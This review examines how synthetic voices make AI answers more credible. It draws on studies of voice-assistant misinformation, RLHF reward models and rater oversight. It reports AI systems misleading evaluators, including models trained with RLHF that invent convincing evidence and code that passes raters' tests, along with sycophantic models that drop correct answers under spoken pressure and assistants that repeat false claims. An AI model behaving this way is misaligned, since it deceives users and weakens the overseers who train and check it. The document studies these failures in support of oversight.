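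Checking a statement against known facts works as well for AI systems as for people, because a wrong deadline is wrong whether a clerk or a chatbot gives it. The check can show that a statement is false, but not why it is false. It also helps only people who check, and many participants in the chatbot experiment never did.

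## What does a voice add to the credibility of an AI system's words?

To test what a voice adds, Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, gave 399 people in Germany the same answers as either text or speech. Participants thought the answers came from a new product called Yoursearch. One group believed it was a search engine and read the answers on a screen. The other believed it was a smart speaker and heard Amazon's Alexa voice read them aloud.

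Each person received six answers, three accurate and three containing false information. The questions were about health risks, simple facts such as the number of bones in the human body, and what to do in a particular situation. One answer gave correct advice on stopping a nosebleed, while another recommended feeding a wolf. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it. Gaiser and Utz averaged the three scores into a credibility rating, then repeated the experiment with another 398 people.

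| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, read | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First experiment, heard | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Second experiment, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

The figures for the first experiment come from the paper's statistical model. The paper's text lists the same average for accurate answers in both media, 5.79, which doesn't fit the other results.

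People found the answers slightly more credible when they heard them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both experiments. Hearing the answers raised credibility ratings by about 0.3 points for inaccurate answers and about 0.1 for accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The voice therefore seems to have made people less sensitive to errors, as well as more inclined to believe. In the second experiment, ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers were about 0.47 standard deviations apart for readers and 0.33 for listeners. These gaps measure a similar kind of separation to d′, although nobody had to classify the answers as true or false. Part of the difference between readers and listeners may come from the rating scale, since accurate answers were already rated close to the top and had less room to rise. Even readers gave false answers an average of more than 5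 out of 7.

The experiments used only 12 different answers and one voice. The product also differed along with the medium, because one group thought it was judging a search engine and the other a smart speaker. Some people may trust one product more. The answers were recordings, so nobody asked the speaker a question. Gaiser and Utz point out that people at home often do something else while they listen, which could make them even less critical.

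Utz, in *Hearing or Reading*, describes a message about appendicitis that listed the most common symptoms, then said that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. According to Utz, people noticed contradictions and misinformation of this kind less often when they heard them.

### When the assistant names no source

In the two experiments, some answers named a reputable source, such as a public broadcaster or an official website. Others named a less reliable one, such as a lifestyle magazine, or no source.

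In the first experiment, readers rated unsourced answers 5.37, close to their rating for answers from unreliable sources (5.30) and lower than for reputable ones (5.65). Listeners rated unsourced answers 5.79, almost the same as answers from reputable sources (5.80). They gave a lower rating (5.40) when the voice named an unreliable source, but didn't seem to mind when it left the source out.

The second experiment only partly confirmed this. Listeners again found unsourced answers at least as credible as those from reputable sources (5.91 and 5.81). But the readers' averages were also nearly equal (5.58 and 5.60), and the effect of the source didn't differ significantly between listeners and readers (p = 0.17). However, the paper's regression table shows that readers rated unsourced answers lower, so it is unclear how much the two groups differed.

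If listeners don't notice when a source is missing, they may overlook a common weakness of smart speakers. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 audit by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos in which most of Alexa's responses had no known origin. *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, an earlier audit of Alexa's answers about the news, found problems with the origin of the information and the credibility of its sources.

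Gaiser continued this research in a dissertation she defended in March 2026, which her institute summarises in *Hearing is Believing?* (IWM, 2026). She found that people like the convenience of smart speakers but rarely question the answers, and that they find identical information more credible when they hear it, even without a source. The dissertation may draw on the two earlier experiments, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Gaiser suggests building interactive fact-checking functions into voice assistants, but notes that they will work only if people use them. Many participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened another website.

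### Does a voice always increase trust?

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes a larger experiment with 2,165 American adults. Participants clicked to ask 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking, and an imitation language model replied. Everyone could read the replies, and some also heard a synthetic voice speak them.

People who heard the voice thought the replies were more accurate and the system more human-like. But they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The researchers also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system", which had less consistent effects than the voice. Saying "I" made replies about medication seem more accurate and replies about careers seem less accurate.

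Other experiments found no advantage for speech. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 study of messaging apps by Sundar, Molina and Cho, in which people believed video more than audio or text, with no significant difference between audio and text. Bond and DePaulo also found that people judged human lies about as accurately from recordings as from transcripts.

In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), researchers from the University of Amsterdam compared a text-based shopping assistant with two voice assistants, one of which also displayed the conversation as text. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the 450 participants found the text assistant more human-like than either voice assistant. Seeming human-like improved attitudes to the brand and made people more willing to buy. The voice also took more effort to follow, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade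 them.

The purpose of the conversation may explain some of the disagreement. People expect a shopping assistant to sell them something, so they might direct any extra attention to its motives. Someone who asks how many bones they have has no obvious reason to be suspicious. But the experiments also used different voices, languages and measures, and no study described here varied these one at a time.

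The comparisons between hearing and reading also used prepared answers and voices that predate the conversational voice modes of 2025 and 2026. A system that answers immediately, laughs or lets the user interrupt might seem much more like a person than a recording of Alexa. It would also let a doubtful listener ask it to repeat something. These differences could affect credibility in opposite ways, so the older results are a poor guide to the size of the effect today.

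### A social partner, or words that disappear?

Utz offers two explanations for the extra credibility. A human-like voice may make people feel that they are talking to an intelligent being, so they presume it is telling the truth, as they would in ordinary conversation. Spoken words are also harder to process, because a listener can't look back to check whether one sentence agrees with another.

The American experiment supports the first explanation. Its participants could reread the text while they listened, yet hearing the voice still led them to rate the replies as more accurate. However, the experiment compared ratings of the same replies and didn't measure how well people told accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so it doesn't show whether rereading would have helped them find errors.

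The Amsterdam results don't fit either explanation well. Voice made the assistant seem less human-like, the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. It did demand more effort, as the second predicts, but that effort could make people more wary of persuasion. Even so, someone could become better at recognizing a sales pitch while getting worse at noticing false statements.

People may also trust a machine because it is a machine. Hebbel-Seeger (2026), in *Voices of Authority?!*, played the same AI-generated educational podcast to 60 people but told the two groups different things about its origin. Those who knew that AI had made it felt significantly less need to check the facts. The study is only weak evidence, because it was small and measured what people felt rather than what they did. If the result holds up, sounding human may not be the main reason people believe a synthetic voice.

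Researchers could separate Utz's two explanations by varying how human the voice sounds and whether people can reread the words. The table shows the results each explanation predicts if it alone is correct.

| What people receive | If the voice seems like a social partner | If the problem is that people can't reread |
|---|---|---|
| A voice, with a transcript on screen | Errors remain more credible than in text alone | The extra credibility disappears |
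| Text that vanishes phrase by phrase | Readers notice as many errors as with ordinary text | Readers miss as many errors as listeners do |
| A flat, mechanical voice | Credibility falls towards that of text | Credibility stays the same as with a human-like voice |

The effect of speech should also depend on the type of error. To notice the contradiction about appendicitis, a listener has to remember one sentence while hearing the next, but the advice to feed a wolf can be judged without remembering anything else. If rereading helps readers catch errors, speech should make contradictions harder to notice to a greater degree than single false claims. A voice that felt like a trustworthy companion might make both kinds of error easier to believe.

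### How delivery changes belief

Delivery can make the same words more or less believable. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, studied this with meaningless words. They used software to randomly change the pitch, loudness and timing of each word, then played the versions in pairs to 20 French speakers. In one session, listeners chose which version sounded more dishonest. In another, a week earlier or later, they chose which sounded more certain. Each person heard 880 pairs.

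Goupil and colleagues then used these choices to infer how listeners expected honesty and certainty to sound. The two were very similar. Listeners associated both with a falling intonation, a strong beginning and a steady pitch. They associated a rising intonation, a weak beginning and slow speech with both doubt and lying, although the result for speed was borderline for lying. Average pitch made no reliable difference.

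When the same pair came up in both sessions, listeners gave matching answers about certainty and honesty 61.4% of the time. When they answered the same question about the same pair twice, they repeated their answer only 69.9% of the time for certainty and 66.3% for honesty. By a rough calculation, listeners this inconsistent would give matching answers about 68% of the time if they used exactly the same standard for both questions. The two standards therefore overlap a great deal but are not identical.

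People heard honesty and dishonesty in these words, although none of the words could be true or false and software had produced the variations at random. In the Columbia interviews, where speakers did lie, raters also trusted fast, loud answers, but neither speed nor loudness reliably indicated the truth.

Context can weaken the effect. In a follow-up, Goupil and colleagues told one group of listeners that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, and another that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. This made no difference to how listeners judged certainty, but the poker group disagreed much more about which sounds were signs of lying. Perhaps some of them reasoned that a good bluffer would sound confident. A caller who already suspects a voice assistant might similarly distrust a very confident answer.

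Features unrelated to confidence can also matter. Lab Manager's *What Makes Someone Believe or Reject Science?* reports research by the psychologist Eryn Newman, who found that a recording's sound quality affected whether people believed a scientist, regardless of the scientist or topic. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* describes an experiment there in which 401 people took a test of how extroverted they were. Making the voice assistant more similar to the user led some unvaccinated participants to consider a COVID-19 vaccination. That was a benefit, but the same method might make false medical advice more persuasive.

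### Accents

In 2010, Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar asked Americans to judge statements such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can". Participants rated the statements as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent than when the speaker was a native. One explanation is that people find an unfamiliar accent harder to understand and mistake this difficulty for a reason to doubt the statement. Experiments with regional accents have produced less consistent results, and several found no effect on credibility.

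An accent can also make a synthetic voice more believable. On a 100-point scale, American listeners rated accurate answers about 12 points higher than inaccurate ones when the voices sounded American, but only about 8 points higher when the voices sounded British. Listeners who rarely used voice assistants also rated the British voices' answers as slightly more accurate overall, while regular users rated the two accents about equally. Each accent had only four voices, so some of the difference may come from the particular voices rather than their accents.

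Effort alone should have put the British voices at a disadvantage, but Americans may associate a British accent with education or expertise.

### An authoritative voice for a false answer

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company could deliberately use vocal delivery to influence people. They made synthetic female voices in Mandarin that sounded authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, each at a normal and an exaggerated strength, and compared them with a neutral voice like a commercial assistant's. Thirty-six people, with an average age of 22.6, completed shopping and question-answering tasks on a website.

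In one task, participants chose between pieces of information, and the researchers wanted them to select a particular false one. An authoritative voice raised the proportion who chose it from 22.7% with a neutral voice to 77.3%. An emotional voice raised it from 27.2% to 81.8%, and a friendly voice from 34.8% to 55.9%. When participants chose a product, the normal authoritative voice raised selection of the target from 2.9% to 35.3%, and an exaggerated version raised it to 61.7%.

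Zhang and colleagues describe the last result as an increase of more than 2,000%, but 2.9% of 36 people is about one person. The effect is still large, though the sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable. People may also choose an option that stands out without becoming more convinced that it is true.

When participants rated their trust in answers instead, the effects were much smaller and sometimes reversed. On a seven-point scale, an emotional voice raised trust from 4.97 to 5.20, but a friendly one lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42 and an urgent one from 4.78 to 3.85. One participant thought the friendly voice was too casual for the subject. In another question-answering task, designed to make people overlook information, the emotional voice lowered trust from 4.41 to 3.47.

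It is also hard to say which feature of the voice was responsible. Zhang and colleagues intended the authoritative voice to be low and the friendly one to be higher, but at normal strength the friendly voice had the lower average pitch (225 hertz versus 238). The authoritative voice was also slower than the neutral one, whereas the French listeners had associated faster speech with certainty. Authority may come from a combination of features, or from how well the voice suits the task and the language.

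Recognising the tone didn't protect people. After the experiment, participants identified the voices' styles correctly 76.1% of the time, and many said tone had influenced their decisions. One said awkward pauses suggested hesitation or deception, although the researchers had added the pauses with software.

### Why a designer's choices are not evidence

A listener can learn something from a person's confident tone if that person sounds confident more often when telling the truth. Suppose that 10% of a shop clerk's answers are false, and the clerk sounds confident when giving 80% of the true answers and 60% of the false ones. Of every 1,000 answers, the clerk will sound confident in 780, of which 60 will be false. A customer who hears a confident answer can lower their estimate of the chance that it is false from 10% to about 7.7%.

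Now suppose a voice assistant is also wrong 10% of the time, but its developer has made every answer sound confident. A confident answer still has a 10% chance of being false, because the tone is the same for true and false answers. A customer who trusts the assistant more for sounding confident is making a mistake, even if the same habit is slightly useful with the clerk. The same is true of an accent, a friendly manner or a clean recording if the developer uses it for every answer.

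A developer could make the delivery more informative, for example by having the voice sound unsure whenever the model is likely to be wrong. Listeners would then need evidence that the hesitations match the errors. Even a well-matched voice would help them judge only how likely an answer is to be right, not whether the shop had instructed the assistant to mislead them, because the shop could have the assistant state a deadline it knew was false in the most confident voice available.

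### How often do voice assistants repeat false claims?

A believable voice does more harm if the assistant often says things that are false. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a test in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tried 20 false claims on OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. Five were about health, five about American politics and five about global news, and the other five came from foreign disinformation campaigns.

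The testers used three prompts for each claim, so each assistant received 60 prompts. The first was a neutral question about whether the claim was true, and the second was a leading question that assumed it was true and requested more details. The third imitated someone trying to spread the claim, for instance by requesting a radio script that presented it as fact. The testers counted an answer as a failure if it repeated the claim as fact, but not if it corrected the claim or avoided the question.

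Gemini Live failed 14 times (23%), ChatGPT Voice 13 times (22%) and Alexa+ never. Gemini repeated foreign disinformation in 6 of 15 tests and ChatGPT in 5 of 15. For example, each produced a radio segment claiming that the children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims. But ChatGPT repeated none of the false health claims, and Gemini repeated one.

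Most of the failures came from the requests for false scripts. The report is inconsistent about which assistant failed 45% of these and which failed 50%, but together they failed 19 out of 40. That leaves 8 failures in the other 80 tests, or 10%. The 10% figure is more relevant to someone who asks an honest question, though it covers both leading and neutral questions. A person who asks for a false radio script already knows it is false, but the audience might be deceived.

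The audit had no listeners, so it can't show whether anyone would have believed the answers. The testers also didn't give the same prompts to the text versions of the assistants, so the results don't show whether voice made failures more likely. Twenty claims are too few to measure a low failure rate precisely. Even if Alexa+ failed on 5% of similar prompts, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 60 independent ones.

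Blachez and colleagues suggest that access to accurate news can prevent these failures. An Amazon executive told them that Alexa+ uses information from news organisations, including the Associated Press and Reuters, and has safeguards against harmful or inaccurate content. But the audit didn't test the news sources separately from the safeguards, so either could explain the result.

### A direct test of lie detection in AI speech

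None of these researchers asked people whether a speaking AI system was lying to them. Gaiser and Utz measured belief in false answers, Goupil and colleagues used meaningless words, and Zhang and colleagues mainly recorded choices and trust. For a direct test, researchers would need to know whether the system's statements were true and why it made them. Some people would hear the statements and others would read them.

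Researchers could use the shop with the 30-day limit. One assistant would have instructions to give a false deadline, another would have an outdated policy with the same deadline, and a third would answer correctly. Participants would judge separately whether each answer was false and whether the assistant was deceiving them. The researchers could calculate d′ and the criterion for each judgement, once for listeners and once for readers.

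If the first two assistants spoke the same sentence in the same synthetic voice, their recordings would be identical, and no listener could tell deception from error. A speech model that generates its own prosody might make the two sound different. If researchers found such a difference, they would have to repeat the test with other models before recommending it to listeners as a sign of deception.

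The test would also have to be large. If readers were right 54% of the time and listeners 49%, researchers would need about 1,560 independent judgements in each medium to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of one percentage point, similar to the gaps between media in research on human lies, they would need about 39,000 in each.

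## What do these errors do to the testing, training and oversight of voice systems?

When a customer believes a false answer, usually only that customer is harmed. A rater's mistake can affect many more people, because developers use raters' choices to train AI systems. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system produces two responses to the same request, and raters choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which responses raters would choose and gives them higher scores. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses that score well.

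### How training rewards a missed lie

Suppose a customer calls the shop on day 35, after the 30-day limit, and asks to return a coat. An honest assistant would say it is too late. A false answer would be "Of course, just bring it in."

In a hypothetical test, raters compare an honest answer with a false one in 100 cases like this. In 30 cases, they recognise the false answer and choose the honest one. In the other 70, they choose whichever answer sounds more helpful, which is the false one 80% of the time. They therefore choose the false answer in 56 cases and the honest one in 44.

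Many reward models convert such results into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the gap between two scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that one response beats the other:

score gap = ln(56/44) = 0.24

Training then makes high-scoring responses more common, while limiting how far the system moves from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. Applied to the coat, it gives:

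new odds of the false answer = old odds × e^(β × 0.24)

Here β is how strongly training pushes for higher scores. If the assistant originally gave the false answer 20% of the time, training would raise that to about 45% with a β of 5 and nearly 75% with a β of 10, so a slight preference among raters can make the false answer the assistant's usual one. It counts as deception here because it now serves a goal that came from training.

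Raters can prevent this without catching every lie. If they recognised the false answer in 50 cases instead of 30, they would prefer it in only 40 comparisons, and training with a β of 5 would reduce it from 20% of answers to about 3%. With these numbers, training makes the false answer rarer whenever raters recognise more than 37.5% of the lies.

Raters' general tendency to believe what they hear may do little harm in this kind of test, because it makes both answers seem more credible and so largely cancels out. But raters who are less able to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones would choose the false answer more often. Gaiser and Utz's listeners showed this weakness, rating accurate and inaccurate answers closer together than readers did.

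Shapira and colleagues studied a related problem, sycophancy, in which a system agrees with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections.

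They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and more accurate on the others, as they had predicted from their theory. The researchers used only text and instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting responses, so the 30–40% may not apply to spoken conversations.

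The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. In the coat example, a penalty of 0.24 would cancel the gap, so training would stop making the false answer more common, though the assistant would still give it 20% of the time. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect such responses. If the detector made mistakes, the assistant might learn to exploit them.

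*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar case in a product that people were using. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was incredibly powerful.

### A disputed experiment on convincing raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect on raters, though it is now a few years old and used small models. It compared models before and after training on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which raters had ten minutes to check.

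Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and one based on users' general preferences between chatbots. They based the reward for programs on passing two simple tests, because raters tended to write simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
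|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved more of their outputs, although those outputs were hardly more often correct. The raters put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

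Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could not determine which answers were right. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which was too short to settle the question in about 86–88% of cases. Being right could therefore add little to its reward, so it learned to be persuasive.

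Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They fixed only one of the three setups and did not repeat the test with human raters. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. Their work leaves little reason to rely on the size of the effect Wen and colleagues reported, but it doesn't overturn the finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from the models trained this way.

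The same flaw can also arise when training voice systems. A rater who hears the shop's assistant without seeing the returns policy is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage. Both can reward an answer only for sounding right, because they have nothing to check it against.

### The same words, heard and read

Developers often make preference data for speech by having a synthetic voice read out conversations collected as text. This saves work, but developers who do it are assuming that people want the same things from an answer whether they read it or hear it. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested that assumption with 100 prompts, each with two chatbot responses. Of the 94 raters, 48 read the responses and 46 heard them in a synthetic voice. Both groups read the earlier conversation.

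Each rater judged two responses to each of 20 prompts. They read or heard the responses one after the other, rated each from 1 to 100, and then chose the better one or called it a tie. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before continuing, but could replay it as often as they liked.

Going by average ratings, readers and listeners preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as if both groups had chosen at random. Much of this disagreement would probably have occurred even if both groups had used the same medium. When Broukhim and colleagues randomly split one group in half, using sets of 30 prompts, the two halves agreed on only about 55% of the winners. Half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one, but by a rough calculation, two full groups using the same medium would still agree on only about 59%. The 53% agreement between readers and listeners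 is too close to 59% to prove that hearing and reading lead to different choices.

A separate analysis of individual ratings gives better evidence. It found that whether responses were written or spoken made no consistent difference to which one people favoured overall, but changed preferences in different directions on different prompts. A developer therefore can't adjust preferences collected on text to fit speech by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

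Broukhim and colleagues also calculated how many raters a developer needs. Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than from differences between raters or chance. If r is the reliability of one rater, then for the average of k raters:

reliability = (k × r) / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For listeners, r was 0.31, so the formula gives a reliability of about 0.58 for three raters and 0.80 for nine. Researchers usually call 0.80 good. Readers were slightly less consistent, with an r of 0.24 and a reliability of about 0.74 for nine raters, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

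Nine raters may still be too few to tell which of two responses is better. The reliability figures also reflect differences between prompts, since the responses to one prompt may all be better than the responses to another. Preference data depends on the smaller difference between two responses to the same prompt. In that comparison, a single listener's ratings matched the whole group's choice only about 60% of the time.

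Agreement between raters also doesn't measure their accuracy. If all nine raters trust a confident voice, their ratings will agree closely but may favour a confident lie every time. Hiring more raters reduces the effect of random differences between them, but not the effect of a bias they share.

Two biases in the ratings matter for anyone designing such a test. Raters scored the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they read or heard the responses. Developers can balance this by varying the order. Longer responses also scored higher, but length influenced readers about 40% more than listeners. Listeners can't see at a glance how long an answer is and have to hear all of it.

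Listeners also chose between responses they had rated more similarly. When they preferred one response, their ratings of the two differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. A developer who ignored preferences where the ratings differed by less than 30 points would discard more than half of the listeners' choices but less than half of the readers'.

### A broken instruction that listeners let pass

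One prompt asked for a professional wrestling story covering six months. One response told a richer story, but it crowned the champion after three months and stopped partway through. Readers gave it 44.9 points and the other response 72.9, while listeners gave it 90.1 and the other 72.6. One listener noticed glitches in the sound but thought it told "a much better story".

To check whether a story covers six months, a listener would have to keep track of the months while following 72 seconds of narration, whereas a reader can look back over the text. Training on these ratings would reward a model for telling an exciting story even if it ignored the six-month instruction.

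Listening can also expose faults that readers tolerate. In another case, a response recommended something light to watch and then continued with invented dialogue. Readers, who seem to have skipped the extra text, rated this response about as highly as the other one (68.4 and 66.4). Listeners had to hear it all and rated it only 33.7, compared with 75.2 for the other.

Both examples are among the three largest disagreements in the study, so they don't show what usually happens. Neither involves deception. Broukhim and colleagues measured which responses people preferred and did not label any as lies, so the study can't show whether listeners miss more lies than readers do. But a false deadline is also a detail that a listener has to remember and check, and people tend to find false answers more credible when they hear them.

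### Speaking to the system and hearing it reply

Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing? Evaluating and Analyzing Audio Language Model Sycophancy with SYAUDIO*, found that testing a voice system by typing questions and reading the answers could miss a serious weakness. They asked models multiple-choice questions and then added a misleading cue, such as "Are you sure?" or a suggestion that another answer was right. In one comparison, three models or model families received the same mathematical and moral questions, with the question, the cue or both spoken.

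| Question | User's cue | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 14.05% | 30.56% |
| Text | Speech | 18.44% | 24.37% |
| Speech | Text | 18.52% | 19.14% |
| Speech | Speech | 41.51% | 22.67% |

When everything was spoken, the models abandoned right answers about three times as often as when everything was written. They were no better at accepting valid corrections, so they were more easily swayed rather than more open to evidence. The models differed widely. Qwen2-Audio abandoned 35% of its right answers in text and 80% in speech, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned under 4% in text and about 20% in speech. Newer models may do better.

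Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may retain a spoken question less reliably and respond more strongly to a spoken challenge, so some changed answers may reflect confusion rather than deference. Their measure counts any change from a right answer, even to a wrong answer the user never suggested. But in the two conditions where the user supplied an answer, the model's new answer usually matched the user's.

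A test of a voice system for people in distress seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-realtime model would encourage people to depend on it instead of seeking human help. They wrote 38 conversations of seven turns each, in which a user gradually reveals a problem such as depression or bereavement and finally asks the model to do something like "be my therapist" or "check in on me every day". Agreeing to check in would also be a false promise if the system had no way of contacting the user.

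The model accepted 58% of these requests when it replied in speech and 63% when it replied in text (p = 0.73), so voice was no worse in this test. But the test included only 38 conversations, and by a rough calculation the result is compatible with voice being anywhere from about 9 percentage points worse to 20 points better.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different parts of the conversation. Yao and colleagues varied whether the model received the user's words as speech. Kim and colleagues kept the user's side spoken and varied only the model's replies. The harm may therefore come from how a model handles spoken input rather than from speaking its answer. In a separate test by Kim and colleagues, gpt-realtime was less accurate on medical questions when they were spoken, by 3.4 percentage points in a neutral version and 5.1 when the user sounded scared. A tester who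 types every question would miss this kind of error, even if the system replied aloud.

### What a reviewer misses without the sound

Kim and colleagues had another language model judge from the transcript whether the model had accepted a request, and they analysed the sound separately. When the model replied to the final request, its voice was faster, lower and quieter than at the start of the conversation, and its replies were about 4.5 seconds shorter. A reviewer with only the transcript might approve a reply because it directed the user to professional help, without noticing that the voice had begun to sound hurried.

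It is uncertain how much this matters to a distressed user. Two people rated the warmth of 30 clips, and their ratings agreed poorly (a reliability of 0.13).

A transcript is still better for checking facts. A reviewer can compare a written deadline with the returns policy and search hundreds of calls for the words "14 days". Reading is also quicker. Broukhim and colleagues' raters took an average of 79 seconds to judge a pair of responses in text and 136 seconds in audio. A company that needs to check both facts and delivery could read most calls and listen to those where the tone might mislead.

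### Live calls and recordings

Someone monitoring a live call can stop the assistant before the customer acts on a lie, for example by throwing away a receipt. But the monitor has only a few seconds to judge each answer, and speech is the hardest form to check. A reviewer with a recording can pause it, look up the policy and compare the answer with what the assistant told other customers, but by then the original customer may already have acted on the lie.

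Reviewers probably won't be more accurate just because they weren't in the conversation, since onlookers in Bond and DePaulo's review weren't significantly more accurate than the people taking part. Recordings are useful mainly because they give the reviewer time to find evidence.

During a live call, an overseer may challenge the assistant by asking whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because it has found a mistake or because it is giving in to pressure, and that the two look the same from outside. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models abandoned more correct answers when the challenge was spoken. An overseer who asks aloud could therefore cause the assistant to drop a correct answer for a wrong one, and conclude that the check had worked.

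### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

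Knowing about over-reliance may not be enough to protect listeners, just as recognising a voice's tone didn't protect people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. An overseer who can't see the returns policy would also have little to rely on except the assistant's answer.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU's rules on high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A voice system that interviews job applicants would probably fall under the first date. A shop's voice assistant that only answers questions about returns would probably not count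 as high-risk, so the shop would decide for itself how closely to check what the assistant tells customers.

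## Can training, better questions or statistical calibration correct the errors?

A company that relies on people to check its voice assistant for deception could train them, give them a simple rule to follow or have them ask better questions. It could also use statistics to correct the results of their judgements. Researchers have tested most of these methods with human liars and a few with language models.

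### What training improves

Across 30 experiments comparing trained and untrained judges, training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. Each judge assessed about 20 statements, so if their scores differed mainly by chance, this is a gain of nearly 4 percentage points, such as from 54% to 58%. The true average may be lower, because the effect was 0.37 in published experiments but 0.20 in unpublished ones, and other experiments with weak results may be missing from the 30.

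The gain depended on what the judges learned.

| What the training covered | Experiments | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each answer was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Visible behaviour | 7 | 0.28 |
| Voice, such as pitch and pauses | 4 | 0.03 |
| Visible behaviour and voice together | 10 | 0.21 |
| The content of the statement | 10 | 0.52 |

Training people to listen to the voice, which a company might try first for AI speech, made almost no difference. The four experiments on this training included only 194 people, so a small benefit is still possible, but the result fits the evidence that vocal cues reveal little about lying. Content training taught people to look for features of real memories, such as descriptions of place and time, spontaneous corrections and admissions of having forgotten something.

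Judges learned from feedback whether they were right, but not why. Most of the small benefit from feedback came from one experiment, and without that experiment the gain falls to 0.06. People who received feedback while practising recognising synthetic voices did improve a little, perhaps because those recordings contained flaws they could learn to hear.

Training sessions of 20 minutes or less did not improve accuracy on average, while longer ones improved it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Lectures and videos without written material did not help either. Written instructions did, possibly because people could reread them. The courses also differed in other ways, so these comparisons are only a rough guide to the effects of length and format.

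Researchers need separate scores for lies and truths to tell whether training improves sensitivity or only shifts the criterion. Only 11 of the 30 experiments reported them. On average, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations for lies and 0.06 for truths, though the gain for truths could be due to chance. The results also depended on whether the course taught signs of lying or of truthfulness. The table shows the estimated effect of each kind of course on Bond and DePaulo's average judge, assuming the judge hears ten lies and ten truths.

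| Judge | Lies caught | Truths believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47% | 61% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Taught signs of lying | about 56% | about 60% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Taught signs of truthfulness | about 51% | about 73% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The untrained d′ of 0.20 comes from the average rates and is slightly below the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found by averaging d′ itself across studies.

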